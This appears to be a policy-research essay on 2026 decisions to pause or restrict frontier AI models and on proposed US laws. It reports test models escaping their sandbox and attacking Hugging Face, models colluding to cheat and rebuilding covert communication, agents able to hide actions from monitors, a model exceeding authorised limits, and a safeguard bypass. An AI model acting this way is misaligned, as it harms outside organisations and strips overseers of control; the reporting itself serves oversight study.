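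Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed the export controls. This was the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

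The government and Anthropic disagree about how this happened. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* repeats a report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

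It is also unclear whether the government asked for the test. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials had in effect arranged an outside evaluation, and Jassy's call was less accidental than it looks. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. Nobody has published evidence for that suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company.

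### How strong was the evidence against Fable 5?

When the order arrived, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

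If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this particular skill from attackers, because other models on the market already had it (r was already 1 in the earlier substitution formula). But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Officials may have worried that somebody who could get past one safeguard would eventually get past others and reach the skills that were the reason for withholding Mythos from the public.

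The government let Anthropic restore its models in stages, starting on 26 June with Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

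Anthropic did describe a technical change, contrary to NDTV Profit's report. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the order, since the same department had treated the old safeguards as a reason to take the model off the market.

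Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
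- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of use:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would at least have known where they disagreed.

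### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two days after the order, Reuters repeated a report that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other companies. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

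OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

The government published no test result to justify the request. OpenAI had been showing the model for about a month to officials, who were worried about hacking. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it was below the "critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term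 default because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI got a green light on 7 July. It announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. A White House official said there had been no green light because companies don't need permission. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

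OpenAI formally made the decision, but it had good reason to think that refusing would be worse than a two-week delay. Less than two weeks earlier, Amodei had refused a similar request, and the government had responded with an order that took his company's best models off the market.

The request may also have made the action against Anthropic more effective. GPT-5.6 first appeared while Fable 5 was still suspended, so a full launch would have given Anthropic's customers a powerful new alternative. A government that restricts two leading developers at once makes customers less likely to switch from one to the other, which neither company can do alone.

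### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR later investigated and counted about 1,200 AI agents in the test, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

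OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

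OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, checking its research workloads one at a time. It isolated risky programs more strictly and cut more of them off from the internet. It extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools before the attack. Detectors now look for signs of trouble inside the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

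Serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This works like a small if-then commitment, and it is stricter than most of the published frameworks. Uncertainty is a reason to stop, and staff can act without waiting for the chief executive to weigh the commercial cost. However, the pause may be brief and affect only one run, so it costs OpenAI much less than withholding a product.

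### Restrictions on Astra and a second pause

That summer, OpenAI was evaluating a model called Astra. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It required its strictest security for all work on the model and paused many training and test runs until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that finding. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities. An evaluation had led OpenAI to attach conditions to the model inside the company and at release, but not to cancel it. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which sets the levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Like Anthropic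 in February, it was doing so as its models approached the highest thresholds.

Later in September, a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. OpenAI said the agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses they had used (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

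OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there might still be one that takes more effort. OpenAI did not announce the restart of training until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A day before that announcement, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in regular use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In this case, outside evaluators brought about changes at a developer without any pause, because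 the company had a reason to fix what they found.

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, repeating a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI made the decision because of its own tests, before any outsider had reported harm from the model.

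### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic found the three break-ins by its own models when staff reviewed the records of 141,000 test runs. In August it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

Halting the tests meant less evidence, but the break-ins had happened during tests. Testing a model that can escape takes money and researchers' time, and it can also harm organisations that never agreed to take part. A good evaluation of hacking ability therefore needs both secure systems to run on and somebody able to act on the result.

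By the end of November, Anthropic had held back in three other ways, which news reports sometimes treated as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the first two. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

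Third, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security problem had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News. Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and to set up computers that protect model weights better. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

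The delay came shortly after METR estimated how much Anthropic had sped up. Amodei argues that development has to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, so evidence about speed supports his case. However, neither he nor METR has shown that this estimate caused the delay. If it did, it would be a rare example of a developer acting on a measured trend before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They should be able to see much more of the evidence than outside testers usually do, but Anthropic will decide whether January is soon enough.

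### Did rivals fill the gap?

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the critics' expectation that one developer's restraint won't stop the others. But the release alone doesn't show that Google replaced what OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI was concerned that Astra went beyond what it was authorised to do, and a rival model with similar skills might not have that fault. Google would probably have released a new model around then anyway.

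The timing also counts against the strongest form of the futility argument. Anthropic announced its training delay about two weeks after Google's release, so a competitor's new model did not stop it from slowing down. But the delay was short and applied to a model Anthropic hadn't trained yet. Keeping a finished product off the market for a year while Google sold a comparable one would be a much harder test.

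Amodei has said that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. His recent decisions show that competition leaves room for delays of weeks, but not what he would do if the evidence called for a delay of years.

### Warnings that changed little

OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face attack, according to a timeline cited in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Models in training had worked together to cheat on impossible tasks, and OpenAI noticed only after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their means of communicating, which they later used in the attack.

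If this second-hand account is accurate, OpenAI had the evidence and the power to act but did too little. Its engineers fixed the fault that caused the outage without dealing with the model behaviour behind it. Critics who focus on institutions' lack of power overlook this kind of failure. A better explanation of what the models were doing might have led to a longer pause, which is a reason to do more decision-support research.

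Governments can't respond to evidence that developers keep to themselves. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in a test the previous May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google released Gemini 4 Neon two months later.

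Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which developer should respond. In September, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in other cases, but Transluce could not confidently say that these agents were OpenAI's.

External reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming but could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If managers had already decided, the safety case may have added nothing to that decision, even if it was good research. The reviewers could have checked this if they had known when managers received the safety case and had a record of what managers would have done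 without it.

### What prompted action, and who decided

The pauses and restrictions described here come to twelve decisions:

| Decision | What prompted it | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Mythos from the public | Tests | Anthropic | February to June |
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Test by Amazon | US government | 18 days |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to selected companies | Expected danger | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
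| Pause training of models intended for release | Incident | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| Hold the largest training run | Incident, and tests of Astra | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| Halt some tests and training | Incident | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Restrict Astra's hacking skills | Tests | OpenAI | Open-ended |
| Pause training of the most capable models | Incident | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | OpenAI | No new date given |
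| Pause general release of new models | Tests | Anthropic | Until classifiers improve |
| Limit employees' use of a model | Unfinished tests | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Delay training of the next model | Expected danger | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

Tests prompted six of the decisions, incidents four, and an expectation of danger two. The categories overlap a little, since OpenAI had both an incident and a worrying test result to consider when it held back its largest run.

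Incidents mostly led developers to stop training, while test results mostly led to restrictions on who could use a model and for what. This makes sense, because a model that escapes during development shows that the developer's own systems are unsafe, whereas most tests measure what a user could do with the model. But it also means that developers rarely stopped training until something had gone wrong, which strengthens Marius Hobbhahn's case for outside testing during training.

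Developers decided ten of the twelve cases without any known government request. The government ordered one restriction and asked for another, both on models that were about to go on sale or had just been released for sale. Developers made all four of the decisions that followed incidents.

The count can't be used to estimate q, the probability that someone enforces a warning, because it includes only cases in which somebody acted and the public found out. Nobody outside the companies knows how many warnings managers received and overrode. The developers also supplied most of the explanations, and a company behind schedule has a reason to describe the delay as caution.

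Even so, some decision-makers were able to act on evidence about AI. Two of the leading developers gave up time and revenue because of what they had learned, and the US government acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon's chief executive. The same events are weaker evidence for the value of independent evaluators. As far as public accounts show, none of the twelve decisions began with a warning from an organisation like METR. The evidence came mainly from developers' own staff, or from companies such as Amazon and Hugging Face that had their own reasons to look for it. Outside evaluators contributed most clearly by explaining the Hugging Face attack afterwards and by finding weaknesses that OpenAI then said it had repaired.

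## Has evidence about AI created new powers to act?

Defenders of decision-support research claim that evidence can give institutions new powers. If they are right, there should be cases since 2023 in which somebody gained the power to stop or restrict an AI system because of what researchers had found.

### Four ways evidence could build power

| What evidence might do | Why it could help | What would count as proof |
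|---|---|---|
| Make a danger common knowledge | Officials who worry privately may act once they know that everyone else has seen the evidence too | Officials change their position after a finding and cite it |
| Supply tests and thresholds | A law can't require a test or a safety plan that nobody has designed | A law copies something researchers devised earlier |
| Train inspectors | People who learn to test models at a non-profit can later do it for a regulator | They work for a body that can demand access |
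| Give a coalition a reason to form | Groups with different interests may agree about one clear danger | They back the same measure and name the evidence |

Proving that evidence created new powers also requires showing that somebody can now do something they couldn't do before. A hearing or a joint statement may lead to new powers later, but it creates none by itself. Dates matter too, because a bill introduced a week after an accident may have been in draft for months.

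### From testing GPT-4 to a British institute

In early 2023, Beth Barnes's team, which later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's account of the model's safety describes a test in which GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, by claiming to have poor eyesight. That April, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models, to build up Britain's own AI capability and to make AI safe. ChatGPT had made the technology famous only months earlier, so Barnes's tests were at most one influence among several on the decision.

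The taskforce turned towards safety over the summer. Its first progress report, in September, listed Barnes's team among the organisations that would help it assess new models. In October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent institute and argued that companies shouldn't be left to judge the safety of their own models. To explain the danger, he cited his government's own assessment and a statement by hundreds of AI experts who ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

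Ministers therefore publicly cited expert warnings as their reason to act, and evaluators later supplied some of the know-how. The institute might well have existed without the GPT-4 tests, but it would have had fewer experienced people to learn from.

Early testing also helped governments build expertise in evaluating models, but without the legal power to demand access to them. In November 2024, the British institute and its new American counterpart published their first joint test of a model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented" when the testers tried jailbreaks. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the British institute also depended on developers' consent, so developers could refuse access to either.

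### From company frameworks to state laws

The history of if-then commitments offers stronger support for the defenders. METR proposed the format in 2023, and companies then adopted versions of it. In June 2025, Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* for a federal standard requiring developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his argument that although OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies like Anthropic's, companies might become less willing to disclose such information as their models grew more powerful.

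California acted first, with SB 53, a bill focused on disclosure that followed a more punitive one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the bill required published safety frameworks, set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and provided for confidential sharing of internal risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Lawmakers cited developers' voluntary practice as a reason for the law. The opening findings of SB 53 state that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

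Albergotti (2025) writes in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that Anthropic supported California's AI safety bill because it would formalise what the company and others already did. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models cover transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

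California's SB 53 adopted a format that researchers had designed about two years earlier, and it gave the state the power to fine a developer that ignores its own framework. Lawmakers left the important content to the companies, which still choose most of their own thresholds and protections. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

Putting a framework into law can also change what companies write in it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a developer will give the state one document and use another "for real" if it has to. He expects less willing companies to game risk reports in the same way.

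The state laws also provoked opposition. Albergotti heard that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation. The draft federal framework from Obernolte and Trahan would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best yet proposed, but thought its block on state laws made it harmful overall.

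### How Mythos changed opinions in Washington

Test results seem to have affected government most in the spring of 2026. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking skills in April. He saw the change most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security.

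This is close to common knowledge. In his June essay, Amodei explains why it hadn't happened earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, AI looked like a fairly ordinary product to people who considered only what it could already do, and it was hard to persuade most policymakers that it needed more than a hands-off approach. He therefore favoured transparency laws first, so that the evidence they produced could later help lawmakers write precise rules. He thinks Mythos settled whether the risks were real, but he worries that the government's response is at least a year behind the technology.

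The government acted on the new concern in June by issuing an executive order on AI security, taking Fable 5 off the market and asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. None of this gave it a new statutory power to stop a model. The Commerce Department relied on existing export law, so the main change was in officials' willingness to use it.

Another possible explanation is that the administration, which had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, was unusually ready to act against that company. But the request to OpenAI came less than two weeks later, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

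The sequence of events supports the defenders' claim because tests revealed the danger before anyone had reported a disaster. It is weaker support for funding independent evaluators, because Anthropic discovered and announced its own model's abilities and had both commercial and public-spirited reasons to publicise them.

### What the break-ins set off

The July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents produced far more political activity than any evaluation had, although some of it would have happened anyway. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier models, on 23 July, just after the attack became public. The attack may have made the bill more urgent, but the bill grew out of a draft that he and Trahan had released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

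Other proposals refer to the attack directly. When two representatives announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, they cited Hugging Face as an example of how AI agents can launch cyberattacks without people noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidance on finding and controlling agents, which would help organisations manage the danger. The bill would not by itself let anyone withdraw a model.

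Amodei also cited the attack in September when he called for pacing frontier AI development. Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, the closest that competitors had yet come to a coalition. But they endorsed a general aim and gave nobody the authority to enforce it. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation couldn't be rushed.

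Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. METR had investigated what the agents did, and on 30 September its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident, similar patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future cases. The accident created demand for an explanation, and researchers already had one. This fits Barnes's hope that METR could make a political response better informed, but it doesn't show that METR caused the response.

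The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on the same day. However, Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. The Senate and the Commission were both using powers they already had.

In September, six companies also promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee under a White House accord, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so the auditor can embarrass a company that ignores a warning but cannot stop the company. That month the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help one government warn the other quickly about escaped agents. If it led to checks on what each country's developers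 were doing, it could also reduce the fear of being overtaken. Neither government gained the right to inspect or halt a model in the other country.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators are a more substantial change. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what its own risk assessors have. They may publish their findings without asking for approval, with limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

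The arrangement grew partly out of earlier research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial, months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, and judged that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

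METR later obtained much better data for its study of Anthropic's rate of progress, published on 5 November. It spent about 11 weeks analysing internal figures and interviewing Anthropic's staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

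Because METR had closer access, the public learned something from that study that it couldn't have worked out from released models alone. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors commercially and might show them how to go faster. This creates a conflict for decision-support research, since regulators may need the same details that would help a company's rivals.

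Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings implied Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Neither she nor METR could make the company treat the threshold as crossed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

Outsiders disagree about how much the embedded evaluators will be able to do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that reading the documents alone would take up most of their time. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have whole teams of examiners with long-established procedures. Mowshowitz adds that developers have not given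 evaluators everything the phrase "employee-like access" suggests, because the developers still want to protect their intellectual property.

Testers complained in July that they feared losing access to a company's next model if they embarrassed it. The right to publish without approval reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because no American law obliges Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

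### What new powers are on offer?

By the start of December, several proposals would go further:

| Proposal | Who could hold a system back | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House, with changes under discussion |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Circulating among lawmakers |
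| Amodei's five principles | Government agencies or testers they license | Capability passes a threshold without matching safety | Outline for a law |
| OpenAI's statement | Developers, under shared standards | Safeguards are too weak for the next threshold | Invitation to other companies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A permanent ban, with no case-by-case decision | Any "superintelligence" | Announced in September |

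Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. The fullest account is CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on Politico's reporting. The draft sets out this procedure:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.
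2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The risk must involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.
4. No other department, agency or officer may suspend its development, release or internal use.

This would give evaluators in the United States their first legal route from a test result to an order. But the threshold is high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the threshold resembles a clause in California's SB 53. The draft uses its figures to decide when the government may intervene, whereas the California law uses similar ones to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for, which can be worth doing long before a risk is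 imminent.

Many cases could depend on the word "imminent". In the invented example, a flagged system has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is more than enough to justify withholding it. A judge might still refuse to call the danger imminent if the model was on the company's servers and nobody had yet tried to misuse it. The same problem would arise with the hospital report, since patients would be harmed only after a criminal had obtained the model and used it.

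The draft might even make the government slower, because a hearing before a judge takes time. In June the Commerce Department acted about a day after Amazon's warning, without asking a judge. Published accounts don't make clear whether the draft would stop the department from using export law that way again. A judge would, however, better protect companies against arbitrary orders, and the Fable 5 case suggests they may need that protection.

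Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than the October draft. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists its five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, and rules on the pace of development. The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. This would give people time to study the model before it sped up further research.

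Amodei considers two kinds of rules on pace. A law could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block training and release at set levels of capability until safety improves to match. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for progress on safety. That method amounts to an if-then commitment that the company couldn't rewrite. Johnson also reports that Amodei suggested a new law could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted.

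On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and they urged other developers to commit to the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, beginning with showing that people can still monitor what the models do.

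OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has said it will publish its own figures, even though they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

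A common measure of this kind would help a regulator. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The statement gives governments no specific role and leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

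### Too weak or too convenient?

Some critics think no version of these proposals is strong enough. Representative Greg Casar, who, like Senator Bernie Sanders, wants the permanent ban, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts the risk reports and tests will have "teeth", because Amodei hasn't explained who would decide whether a report was good enough. Bullock called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

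Others see self-interest, including Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that rules written for developers with large legal teams let the leading companies "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials given this power. The June framework behind the draft partly answers the first objection by exempting smaller developers. It would apply only to those that train very large models and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

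The treatment of state laws gives critics a better argument. In June, Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override the states unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or its chief executive may be asking for more in public than its lobbyists ask for in private.

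Developers can also affect whether a bill is proposed. According to Newsquawk (2026), which relayed a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is right, Anthropic was able to delay regulation even though it had spent months asking for it.

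### Has political will changed since February?

When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February, Karnofsky had good reason to doubt that regulation would follow. Trump's response in September seemed to confirm those doubts, and Trump later dismissed calls to slow down as coming from "negative forces". Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by the start of December.

But the politics have shifted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Members of both parties also founded a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and investigate when AI systems malfunction.

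Safety research probably explains only part of this. The poll question combined AI with data centres, and Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. A voter worried about electricity bills may help elect a representative who supports legislation to stop dangerous models, but may not care much whether it passes.

The new majority also has limits. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats supported an override, it would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. States may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

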